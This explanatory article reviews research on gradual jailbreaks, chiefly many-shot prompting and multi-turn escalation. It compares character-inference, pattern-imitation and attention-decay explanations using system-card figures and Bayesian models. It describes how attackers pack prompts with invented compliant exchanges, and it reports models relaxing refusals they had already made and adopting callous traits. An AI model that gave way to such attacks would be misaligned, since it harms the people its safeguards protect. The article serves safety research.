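# Why Long Conversations Erode AI Safety Behavior: Character Inference, Pattern Imitation and Attention Decay

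## Gradual jailbreaks and the three explanations

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks depend on one trick request. In a gradual jailbreak, the model's safety behavior weakens as the text it is given gets longer, and no single line of that text accounts for the failure. A model that refuses a harmful request at the start of a conversation may answer the same request after many exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves, or after the user has started with something harmless and worked up to the request in small steps.

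Researchers have repeatedly measured the erosion of safety behavior over long conversations, but they still disagree about its cause. The model may change its estimate of which character it is playing. It may copy the pattern in the text it has just read. Or its original instructions may lose influence as the conversation gets longer. The right fix depends on the cause. Repeating the instructions late in the conversation should work if they have lost influence, but might do very little if the model has inferred that it is playing a villain.

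### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, once for each token in the reply. The text the model receives on each run is its context. In a chat product, the context starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, followed by the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, with markers showing whose turn each one is.

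A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stay fixed during a conversation. If the model behaves differently at the fiftieth message than at the first, the difference must come from the context. The model also has no separate record of what it wrote, so the assistant's lines in an invented dialogue, if formatted correctly, appear exactly where its own replies would.

Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast amount of text by all sorts of writers. Developers then train it to act as an assistant by making good example replies more probable (supervised fine-tuning) and by scoring the model's own replies and reinforcing the ones that do well (reinforcement learning). Refusals come mostly from this second stage, which produces a default speaker, the Assistant character, who is helpful and declines to do harm. This training makes a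 refusal very probable after a harmful request in an ordinary context, but it doesn't install a rule that inspects each request, so other text in the context can make a refusal less probable.

The system prompt is also just text. Developers use it to tell the model what the product is for and how to handle sensitive subjects, and training teaches models to rank it above what users write. That ranking now holds up well under direct attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% robustness on tests in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. But a user openly contradicting the system prompt is a different problem from the system prompt losing influence because fifty pages of conversation have come after it.

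Whether the system prompt's influence fades depends on attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text. At each position, the model scores every earlier position for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and draws information from each position in proportion to its weight. Units called attention heads do this in parallel in every layer of the network. Because the weights must add up to one, adding text can shrink the system prompt's share. If all tokens scored the same, a 500-token system prompt would receive half the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and one percent in a context of 50,000. Real scores are far from equal, and a head that has learned to give high scores to instructions can still give them a large share from far away. A longer context can therefore dilute the system prompt's influence but doesn't necessarily do so.

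### Two forms of gradual jailbreak

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker gives the model one long prompt containing many invented exchanges in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant supplies it. The real request comes at the end. Each invented exchange is a demonstration, which many papers call a "shot". All the assistant's answers in these demonstrations come from the attacker, not the model.

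Multi-turn escalation takes place in a real conversation, where the model writes its own replies. The user starts with a harmless request and goes a little further each time. Anthropic describes such a test for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. A simulated user asked for help with a dating profile, then worked toward invented credentials meant to win the trust of romance-scam victims. Opus 4.7 helped with the profile but did not give in when the user reframed the other requests three times, and on the third it described to the user how the requests had progressed. When an escalation succeeds, each concession the model makes becomes part of the context for the next request.

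A many-shot prompt contains many examples of open misbehavior from its first lines. An escalating conversation may contain nothing objectionable until late, and the model itself wrote whatever objectionable material does appear. Many-shot prompts are much easier to experiment on, since a researcher can change the number, topic or order of the demonstrations and leave everything else alone, whereas in a live conversation every reply changes what the user says next.

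### The many-shot study of 2024

The reference measurements come from the 2024 paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, in which Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude 2.0, a model Anthropic had released in 2023. They filled prompts with varying numbers of demonstrations in random order, ended each with a target request, and used an automatic classifier to count the harmful replies. The requests fell into four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and regulated content.

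The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with 5 demonstrations but worked consistently with 256. For requests for harmful help, the share of harmful replies had not leveled off even at the longest prompts tested, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. The researchers also tested two milder kinds of misbehavior: insults in reply to harmless questions, and "yes" answers to questions that probe for personality traits such as psychopathy. Claude 2.0 adopted both behaviors almost completely. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern on the personality questions.

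The model's resistance weakened gradually, although success rates alone suggest a sudden collapse somewhere between 5 and 256 demonstrations. Anil and colleagues also tracked the probability that the model assigned to a given harmful answer. That probability rose smoothly with the number of demonstrations, following a power law, and it was already rising while every sampled answer was still harmless. More safety training of the usual sort lowered the starting probability, so an attack needed more demonstrations, but the probability still rose as demonstrations were added.

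The researchers tested two defenses against an attack that used 205 demonstrations and succeeded on 61% of deception requests. Placing examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the success rate only to 54%, while placing a written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. The warnings may have worked better because the model responds more strongly to statements than to examples, or because one warning was right next to the final request while the refusals were all far from it. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the defenses differed in both content and position.

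All of these models are several generations old. The percentages are history, and nobody should read them as the present risk.

### Models of 2026 in long conversations

AI labs now run multi-turn tests before they release a model and publish the results in safety reports called system cards. At Anthropic, policy experts describe a synthetic user's persona, goals and tactics. A Claude model plays that user, and graders check whether the model under test behaved appropriately throughout the conversation. The company's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lets readers compare multi-turn results with single-request results in three areas.

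| Risk area (Claude Opus 5) | Single requests, no system prompt | Whole conversations, no system prompt | Whole conversations, with the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% | 69% | 90% |
| Election integrity | 100% | 91% | 91% |

The single-request column shows the share of harmless replies to harmful or risky requests, and the other columns show the share of conversations without a lapse. The conversation scores for suicide and self-harm have a wide margin of error of plus or minus nine points. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, such as real-time monitoring.

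Some of the drop from the first column to the second may be erosion, but a whole conversation also offers more chances to fail than a single request. A model that failed on 1.5% of its replies, early and late alike, would get through ten replies without a failure only 86% of the time. The grading also differs. In the self-harm conversations, reviewers faulted replies for being long and circuitous or for speculating about diagnoses, which is very different from abandoning a refusal. In some of the child-safety failures, the model accepted a benign framing at first, then refused as bad intent became clearer in later turns. This is the opposite of a gradual jailbreak, because the longer context helped the model refuse.

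Anthropic's next *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. It reports that multi-turn results without a system prompt roughly matched those of the predecessor, Mythos 5, but were worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Reviewers who read the transcripts found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn, which is a small-scale gradual jailbreak. They did not find this pervasive, the model still declined the most dangerous operational steps, and the claude.ai system prompt helped. Anthropic nevertheless lists sustaining a safety judgment over a long conversation as an area that needs work. It has since released a successor, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

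OpenAI tests its models with automated attackers that probe the model, read its answers and change strategy over several turns. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better against them than earlier OpenAI models did. Because these attackers differed considerably from those it had trained against, OpenAI considers the result promising evidence that its robustness training generalizes. OpenAI also says in its safety overview that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". However, the published measure counts how many separate attempts the model survives, so it indicates how hard the model is to break but provides little evidence about whether the twentieth turn is riskier than the second.

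*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) scored each reply by its place in the conversation. Across three open-weight models, the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first turn to 15–44% about a hundred messages later. The effect therefore still occurs in 2026, though it is clearer in small open models than in the leading commercial ones, where it is mixed with failures of another kind. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 gave more weight than before to how the user framed the current message, which made it better at resisting open escalation but easier to persuade with a plausible new pretext. A model that fails in this way gives too little weight to the history of the conversation, whereas all three explanations of gradual jailbreaks concern a model that is influenced too much by that history, or by the wrong part of it.

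### Models as players of characters

One of the explanations grew out of an older idea about language models. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, a writer using the name Janus published the essay *Simulators*. It concerns models that have only been pretrained, which will continue a sermon, a forum argument or a ransom note alike. The essay argues that such a model resembles a simulator, and that the preacher and the kidnapper are characters it simulates. The model relates to them somewhat as the laws of physics relate to the objects that move according to them. We can ask what the kidnapper wants, but treating the ransom note as evidence of what the model wants confuses the model with the character.

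Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied the idea to chatbots in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They illustrate it with the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the user's questions about it. If the user asks at the end what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one. They suggest that a chatbot's character works the same way: at any moment the model could continue as many different speakers, and each new line of the conversation rules some of them out.

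This picture began as advice on how to talk about chatbots without crediting them with human minds, and people can follow that advice without claiming anything about what happens inside the network. Post-training has also made the Assistant a far steadier default than anything Janus was describing. But the picture suggests a mechanism, which experiments can test.

### The three explanations

According to the character inference explanation, a model that predicts text by millions of writers has to work out from a passage what sort of person is writing it. Post-training gives the model a strong prior that the speaker on its side of a chat is the Assistant. A demonstration in which that speaker cheerfully helps with a crime is evidence against this, because the Assistant would hardly ever produce it and a less scrupulous character easily would. One such exchange has little effect, but a few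 hundred may overturn the prior. The model then continues as the other character and answers the final request because that character would. Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that if models do update on their context in this Bayesian way, then for any behavior a model is capable of, some sufficiently long prompt will bring it out.

The pattern imitation explanation relies on in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the context with no change to the weights. Models are very good at this. Given a list of English words with their French equivalents, for example, a model will translate the next word. On this account, a many-shot prompt is a similar list of requests and compliant answers, and the model supplies the last answer by continuing the pattern, without representing a speaker. Anil and colleagues found the same power-law curves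 on ordinary question-answering tasks unrelated to safety, and they suspect that related mechanisms underlie both. This is some evidence for pattern imitation, but weaker than it may seem, because a model that inferred a character would also be learning from its context. The two explanations differ over what the model learns, and a model that has inferred a character should also show other traits that imitating the pattern alone would not be expected to produce.

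According to the attention decay explanation, a model's safe behavior depends partly on its system prompt, which stays the same length while the rest of the context grows. As the prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention, its influence weakens, and the model drifts toward how it would behave without those instructions. This can happen even if the later text is harmless, as long as there is enough of it. Anthropic recorded many of its multi-turn failures with no system prompt, so attention decay in this form cannot account for them. It could still explain why a deployed product with careful instructions behaves worse late in a conversation, and the higher scores with the claude.ai prompt show that such instructions provide some protection that could weaken.

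All three explanations could operate in the same model. A long many-shot prompt presents evidence of a bad character, sets up a pattern and puts more text between the system prompt and the final request, so a rising success rate alone doesn't favor any of them. The useful experiments change one of these factors and hold the others fixed. Adding harmless filler is the cleanest test because it lengthens the prompt without giving the model misconduct to learn from. Changing the topic between the demonstrations and the final request is harder to interpret, because the result depends largely on how general a character or pattern the model extracts. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations carried over to a new topic only when they were varied.

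Some cells in the table below are marked "no firm prediction". For instance, repeating a system prompt late in the conversation may remind the model of the Assistant, but character inference alone does not determine how much one reminder counts against a hundred pages of misconduct. Attention decay also doesn't predict what a model will do on questions that its system prompt never covered. In the last row, a stretch of good conduct is weaker evidence under character inference than the bad conduct before it, because a deceitful character can behave well for a while and the Assistant would rarely behave badly.

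| Test | Character inference | Pattern imitation | Attention decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Demonstrations and final request differ in topic | Refusals still weaken, if the demonstrations suggest a character who is harmful in general | The effect shrinks as the topics move apart | Same effect as with matching topics; only length counts |
| (b) The context holds only harmless filler | Little change, since the Assistant could have written it | Little change, since there is no harmful pattern to continue | Behavior that depends on the system prompt weakens |
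| (c) The system prompt is repeated late | **No firm prediction** | Little recovery; the pattern is still in the context | Marked recovery |
| (d) The model is asked unrelated questions afterwards | The new character shows in these answers too | Ordinary answers, perhaps in the demonstrated format | **No firm prediction** |
| (e) Good behavior follows bad | Slow or partial recovery | Recovery as good examples accumulate | No recovery; the added text dilutes the system prompt further |

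## Character inference: the context as evidence about who is speaking

The character inference explanation has a simple mathematical form. Write x for the context, y for a possible reply and c for a character. The probability of the reply is an average over the possible speakers, weighted by how likely each one is:

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|c) · p(c|x)

Here p(y|c) is the probability that character c would give reply y to the latest request, p(c|x) is the probability that c is the speaker given the context x, and Σ_c sums over all characters. If p(c|x) is 99.9% for the Assistant, the model will almost always refuse a harmful request. A long prompt changes the reply by making another character the more likely speaker, while how each character would answer stays the same.

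Bayes' rule fixes how far p(c|x) should move. With only two candidates, the Assistant (A) and a misbehaving character (M), the rule is:

p(M|x) / p(A|x) = [p(M) / p(A)] × [p(x|M) / p(x|A)]

The left side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds that the speaker is M, the misbehaving character, given the context. They equal the prior odds, which safety training makes very small, times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the text is if M is the speaker than if A is. When the demonstrations are independent pieces of evidence, their likelihood ratios multiply. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each demonstration adds a fixed amount to the log odds. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts log odds z back to a probability.

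### A worked example

Suppose the prior odds on the misbehaving character are 1 to 10,000, and each demonstration is twice as probable under that character as under the Assistant. Thirteen demonstrations multiply the odds by 2^13, or 8,192, so the Assistant is still slightly more likely. A fourteenth raises the factor to 16,384, which makes the misbehaving character more likely.

Each demonstration raises the log odds by the same amount, but the probability goes from 0.3% after 5 demonstrations to 9% after 10, 62% after 14 and 99% after 20. Evidence that builds steadily can therefore produce the apparent collapse seen in the many-shot success rates.

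In practice the evidence probably builds more slowly than this. Demonstrations in one prompt resemble each other, and the fiftieth adds little to what the first forty-nine have already shown about the speaker. If the evidence grows only as the square root of the number of demonstrations, the attacker needs far more of them:

| Prior odds on the misbehaving character | Demonstrations needed if each counts in full | Demonstrations needed if evidence grows as the square root |
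|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 14 | 177 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 20 | 398 |

If the character starts out a hundred times less probable, the attacker needs 6 more demonstrations in one case and 221 more in the other. With the square-root rule and prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the probability of misbehavior is 0.05% after 5 demonstrations and 87% after 256. Anil and colleagues saw roughly the same pattern in Claude 2.0, but the numbers in this example are invented, so the resemblance shows only that the account can produce a curve of the right shape.

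The example also omits the possibility that the Assistant is still the speaker and the user forged the dialogue. The demonstrations of misconduct are about as probable under this hypothesis as under the misbehaving character, so the model could not use them to distinguish the two. Because the forgery hypothesis leads to a refusal, a model that gave it enough weight would be hard to sway with any number of demonstrations. But the model can judge whether the lines are genuine only from the text itself.

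### Why a text predictor would infer anything

The idea that next-word prediction involves this kind of inference predates chatbots. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked why a model trained only to continue documents can pick up a task from a few examples. They start from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model predicts it better if it infers that the text is a biography. Given a list that pairs Einstein with German and Gandhi with Indian, the model recognizes fragments of biographies and completes the entry for Marie Curie with "Polish". Xie and colleagues use the term "concept" for the hidden property that the model infers, and a character could be one kind of concept.

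They proved a version of this for an artificial world where each concept is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each. They assumed that the language model matches its training distribution perfectly. If each wrong concept predicts the examples worse than the right one by some average amount per example, its weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and in the limit only the right concept is left.

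The proof requires a condition called distinguishability, which means the evidence inside each example outweighs the noise from the joins between examples. The joins add noise because no real document contains them. A biography, for instance, doesn't jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

In experiments on small networks trained on text from five such processes, accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. It stayed flat when the training text contained a single concept, and the networks failed on concepts absent from their training. For jailbreaks, this suggests that a prompt selects among characters the model has already learned and can't easily build a new one. This limit offers little reassurance, because ordinary training data contains many unpleasant characters.

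It is still unclear how much of this carries over to real models. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a 2026 philosophy paper, accepts that trained networks can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but stresses that the 2021 result is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts.

### The theorem that a long enough prompt exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied the same reasoning to misbehavior. They write the model, before it has read any prompt, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

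P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

The weight w is the prior on bad behavior. A second number, β, measures evidence: each new sentence written by the bad component raises the log odds in that component's favor by more than β on average. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt will then bring the whole model's behavior to within a margin ε of the bad component's, and that it needs no more than this many sentences:

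(1/β) · (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

As in the worked example, the required length is log(1/w) divided by β, where w is the prior weight of the bad component and β is the evidence per sentence. This bound is finite for any w above zero. Making the bad component a million times rarer adds only about 14/β sentences.

However, the theorem assumes that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt, and that its text remains distinguishable from the good component's no matter how long it gets. An appendix relaxes the second assumption by letting the evidence per sentence shrink gradually, much as it does under the square-root rule. But if the good component could write the same text, for instance when helping a novelist draft a villain's lines, the evidence per sentence falls toward zero and the bound no longer applies. The theorem also sets no limit on context length, whereas real models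 have one. Wolf and colleagues point out that limiting prompt length could therefore act as a guardrail in theory.

Two extensions apply to deployed chatbots. If the developer places an aligning prompt at the start, the amount of text needed to overcome it grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The user also needs more text in total in a conversation than in a single prompt, because the model's early replies most likely come from the well-behaved component and count as evidence for it. A refusal at the third message therefore gives some protection at the tenth. If the user starts with harmless requests and then escalates, the model has nothing to refuse early on, so less of this protection builds up.

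The researchers checked this empirically with Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from 2023. Nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a network, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. When they fed the original model text written by the copy, its predictions converged on the copy's within a few sentences, at about the rate their fitted values implied. Because the copy was a stand-in, the experiment demonstrates the dynamics but doesn't test whether the real model is such a mixture.

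Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behavior rarer but make each instance stronger evidence about who is speaking. If the Assistant almost never insults anyone, an insult is very strong evidence that the speaker isn't the Assistant.

### Fitting the equation to a model's answers

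In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the Bayesian account on safety-trained models. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, and used five datasets of 1,000 questions each. Every question asks whether a given statement is something the model would say. Three datasets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning.

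Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 demonstrations in which an assistant answered as a person with the trait would, followed by a new question. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the answer that matched the trait. That answer was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half. A model that only copied one word from the demonstrations would be right half the time, so the tested model's high scores mean that it inferred which answer suited the trait.

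They also changed the model's beliefs by altering its activations directly, a technique called activation steering. They averaged the model's activations over trait-matching answers, did the same for the opposite answers, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction in activation space. Adding a multiple m of this direction to the activations while the model runs pushes the answers toward the trait, and subtracting it pushes them away.

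A single equation covers both interventions:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of demonstrations. The constant b is the log of the prior odds without steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets how much evidence the demonstrations carry. α discounts later demonstrations. At α = 0 each one counts in full, and at α = 0.5 the evidence grows as the square root of N. The sigmoid of the log odds gives the probability of a trait-matching answer. With no steering, b = −9.2 (the log of 1/10,000), γ = 0.69 (the log of 2) and α = 0.5, the equation gives the 177 demonstrations in the worked example.

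In this equation, steering acts as a change of prior, because a·m adds the same amount to b whatever the prompt contains. A steering step of a given size must raise the log odds on a trait by a fixed amount if the network represents the trait as a direction and the log odds rise in proportion to how far the activations lie along that direction. The measurements agreed with this when steering was moderate. Steering toward the trait moved the learning curve to the left, so fewer demonstrations were enough, and steering away moved it to the right. But under very strong steering, the answers fell back to chance even in long contexts.

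For steering strengths that the researchers had held out of the fit, the equation's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five datasets. It also predicts the crossover point, the number of demonstrations at which the trait-matching answer becomes the likelier one:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Predicted and observed crossovers correlated at 0.97. For two other small models, the overall correlation was 0.98 (Qwen-2.5-7B) and 0.97 (Gemma-2-9B). For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation was 0.98, and the model adopted the traits after only a few demonstrations, well before most of the smaller models.

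The steering result is more informative than the shape of the curve, since many smooth functions look like a sigmoid. The researchers computed the steering direction from single questions with no demonstrations in the prompt, yet a given amount of steering could replace a predictable number of demonstrations. A natural interpretation is that both act on one internal quantity, something like the model's belief about the trait. They could also act separately and add up only at the output, which would produce the same combined effect.

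The correlation of 0.98 measures how well the fit predicts results at steering strengths it had not seen. The researchers held out these strengths in groups of two or three neighboring values, and the fit had already included weaker and stronger steering at the same context lengths. Overfitting is not much of a worry, because they fitted four parameters to 725 values for each combination of dataset and model. But the correlation doesn't show that measurements on short prompts can forecast behavior on long ones, which a developer worried about gradual jailbreaks would want to know.

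Each of the 725 values is also an average over 100 randomly chosen prompts, so the average could change smoothly even if the answers to individual prompts flip abruptly at different points. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the equation fits averages better than raw data, and compare this to findings that crowds of people can behave optimally when the individuals in them do not. The questions called for one-word answers, and a model that says "Yes" to a callous statement has not necessarily become willing to write harmful instructions.

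The discount α also needs justification, because Bayes' rule makes the evidence grow in direct proportion to N when the demonstrations are independent. The researchers introduced the discount to match the power laws that earlier studies had measured in language models. Redundancy among demonstrations could justify it, as in the worked example, but the researchers fitted the value of α instead of deriving it from a measure of redundancy.

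### What safety training changes

If the account is right, training can make a model more resistant in two ways. It can lower the model's prior on misbehaving characters, or it can reduce how much each demonstration counts as evidence for them. Only the second would work against prompts of any length.

Anil and colleagues measured which of these happens. In their power law, the negative log-probability of a harmful answer after n demonstrations is C·n^(−k) + K, where a lower value means a more successful attack. When K is zero, this is a straight line on log-log axes. C sets the intercept, which reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is to begin with, and k sets how steeply the line falls. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent k.

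The researchers then targeted the attack itself by fine-tuning a model on harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten demonstrations, and tested it on prompts with up to thirty. The intercept rose again, and the exponent hardly moved. Targeted reinforcement learning on a smaller relative of Claude 2.0 gave the same result. So the model became much less likely to misbehave without demonstrations, but still learned from them about as fast as before.

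Ignoring K, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given success rate is proportional to C^(1/k). If the exponent k were 0.5, doubling C would quadruple that number. Anil and colleagues accept that such a delay might be enough for products with a limited context window, but doubt that it can last as a defense.

One plausible reason that training leaves the exponent unchanged is that a lower prior is enough to satisfy the training examples. Most of them show the Assistant refusing in ordinary contexts, where the misbehaving character only has to be improbable at the start. Even the targeted examples contained no more than ten demonstrations, and if the prior is low enough, the character is still improbable after ten. The model learned from a vast amount of text in pretraining what a long record of misconduct implies about the person responsible, and nothing in this training forces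 it to revise that inference.

Lowering the prior while keeping the evidence the same only approximately produces a higher intercept with the same exponent. In the worked example, the negative log-probability of misbehavior starts at about 9.2 with prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and at about 13.8 with prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000. An early demonstration reduces either value by 0.7, which is a smaller proportion of 13.8, so the second line should start out flatter on logarithmic axes, and the two lines would not be exactly parallel. Testing whether training really changed the prior requires fitting a Bayesian curve directly.

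Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, did that. For two competing behaviors, their curve for the probability of the next example after n demonstrations is:

p = (P₁^(Kn+1)·ρ₁ + P₂^(Kn+1)·ρ₂) / (P₁^(Kn)·ρ₁ + P₂^(Kn)·ρ₂)

ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the priors of the two behaviors, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of a demonstration under each. K (unrelated to the K in the power law) allows demonstrations to count for more or less than one full update. As n grows, the behavior that better predicts the demonstrations dominates both sums, as long as its prior isn't zero.

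They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on many-shot jailbreak prompts and three personality tests. Instruction tuning had lowered the fitted priors on the unsafe behaviors, but the fitted posteriors still rose to their ceiling in both versions as demonstrations accumulated. This suggests that the tuning made unsafe behavior less likely at the start of a context but did not make the model worse at recognizing and resuming it.

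Experiments on toy models suggest that the amount and kind of training affect whether it changes only a model's priors or also its knowledge of each process that generates text. Arora and colleagues trained small networks on text from five artificial processes and then fine-tuned them on one. A little fine-tuning mainly shifted the priors toward the favored process, and larger networks needed more of it before their priors moved. With more fine-tuning, the networks also gave lower probabilities to examples of the other four. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, disturbed the networks' knowledge of every process, including the favored one. Arora and colleagues suggest that real instruction tuning may change only the priors because it uses so little computation compared with pretraining.

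These results are also relevant to Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that safety training makes each instance of bad behavior stronger evidence of who is speaking. If this effect were strong, many-shot attacks should become effective faster as examples are added after training than before it. Anil and colleagues found no marked change in either direction. The two groups measured different things on different models, but so far the evidence for the conjecture comes from a stand-in component and two behaviors.

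Arora and colleagues tested how well the Bayesian curve fit results from seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.163, against 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law, and most differences between the curves were not statistically significant. On the toy data, when fitted to the first 5% of each learning curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law, the next best. The researchers conclude that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove it.

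### The objection that in-context learning is not Bayesian

A Bayesian curve can fit a language model's behavior even if the model isn't doing Bayesian inference, so other research tests whether models obey rules that any Bayesian reasoner must follow. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests one such rule, the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a biased coin and gives a probability of heads for the next one. If it then invents another 100 tosses before predicting again, its prediction should stay the same when averaged over many such runs, because the invented tosses contain no new information about the coin. If the average drifts in one direction, the model is treating its own guesses as evidence.

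Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4 on coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve, and made-up patient records showing whether each patient had a symptom and a disease. Most models passed when they generated 25 coin tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations became more frequent when they generated 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on the bell curve, and both models tested on the patient records failed too. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but they say the main limitation of their work is that the tasks were small and artificial.

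The martingale property matters for multi-turn escalation because the model reads its own earlier replies. For an exact Bayesian reasoner, those replies can't change the probability of a misbehaving character on average. If that probability is 1%, a sampled reply will usually lower it a little and occasionally raise it a lot, and the two effects cancel out. Any systematic drift toward misbehavior would have to come from what the user writes. A model that violates the property could drift toward a new character through its own replies alone. The violations that Falck and colleagues found would therefore make the equations less accurate without making long conversations any safer.

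One reply to the objection is that exactness is the wrong standard. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models change their predictions when someone reorders the same examples, which an exact Bayesian reasoner would not do if the order carries no information. They ask how much this reduces prediction accuracy. After 256 random binary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were worse than the ideal Bayesian ones by 0.020 bits per symbol, and the 14B version's by 0.011 bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit, so these losses are small. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ideal than to those from a simple count of past frequencies, most clearly when the models had seen few examples.

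Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This is the reverse of the 2024 pattern, in which short continuations mostly passed and long ones failed, so the timing of the violation evidently depends on the task. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

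Studies of evidence supplied from outside are closer to the many-shot case, and they show that models usually update in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested models on biased coins and found that they broadly followed Bayesian updates, and it attributed most of the errors to poor priors. Observed flips also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. If that carries over to chat, examples of the model's behavior in the conversation would outweigh the system prompt's statement of how it should behave. But the many-shot study found that a written warning worked far better than examples of refusal, so examples don't always outweigh statements.

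*BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 coin flips, one per turn. Their estimates moved in the right direction, more clearly in larger models. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while large ones frequently became too confident. A model that overreacts to evidence this way would abandon the Assistant character sooner than the demonstrations warranted, which fits how quickly Llama-3.1-70B took on the personality traits.

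The most recent and most negative results come from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), which reports that models from several families and release years fail to perform accurate Bayesian updates when they answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, all of them improved substantially at a version of twenty questions. In one setting, a model receives hypotheses, priors and evidence and must return a posterior. Character inference demands less than this, since even people who cannot compute a likelihood ratio can tell from a few lines that a speaker is hostile.

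Together, these studies rule out the claim that a language model is an exact Bayesian reasoner. Character inference requires only that the model have something like a graded belief about the speaker, that demonstrations shift this belief in the right direction, and that the belief then govern the reply. Approximate updating would be enough for this, but it makes precise forecasts, such as how many demonstrations it takes for a given model's safety behavior to fail, less reliable outside the conditions in which they were fitted.

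### A character or a task

A harder problem is that the equations work for any hidden variable. Xie and colleagues call it a concept and Arora and colleagues call it a task. The algebra is the same if c stands for a speaker. Bigelow and colleagues also tested the model on a task that didn't involve personality, labeling financial news sentences as positive, neutral or negative with the labels systematically swapped. Their equation predicted the model's behavior with a correlation of 0.96, almost as well as for psychopathy.

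Good fits are therefore evidence that something accumulates in the model as demonstrations go by, but they don't show what it is. The balance of "Yes" and "No" answers in the personality tests rules out the copying of a single word, but the model could still be following a more abstract rule, such as "choose the answer that a callous person would choose", without taking on the callous person's other habits. The final question in these tests came from the same set as the demonstrations, where the rule and the character lead to the same answers. They should lead to different answers on other subjects. A rule for filling in questionnaires wouldn't affect the response to a request for travel advice, whereas a callous speaker might well answer that differently too.

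## Pattern imitation: continuing the form of what came before

In its simplest form, pattern imitation means that the model finds earlier text resembling the text it is processing now and repeats whatever came next. It doesn't need to extract anything as abstract as a callous character, or a rule about what callous people would say, from the prompt. Researchers have found circuits that copy text this way inside small language models, whereas the evidence for character inference is mostly curves fitted to behavior.

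### Induction heads

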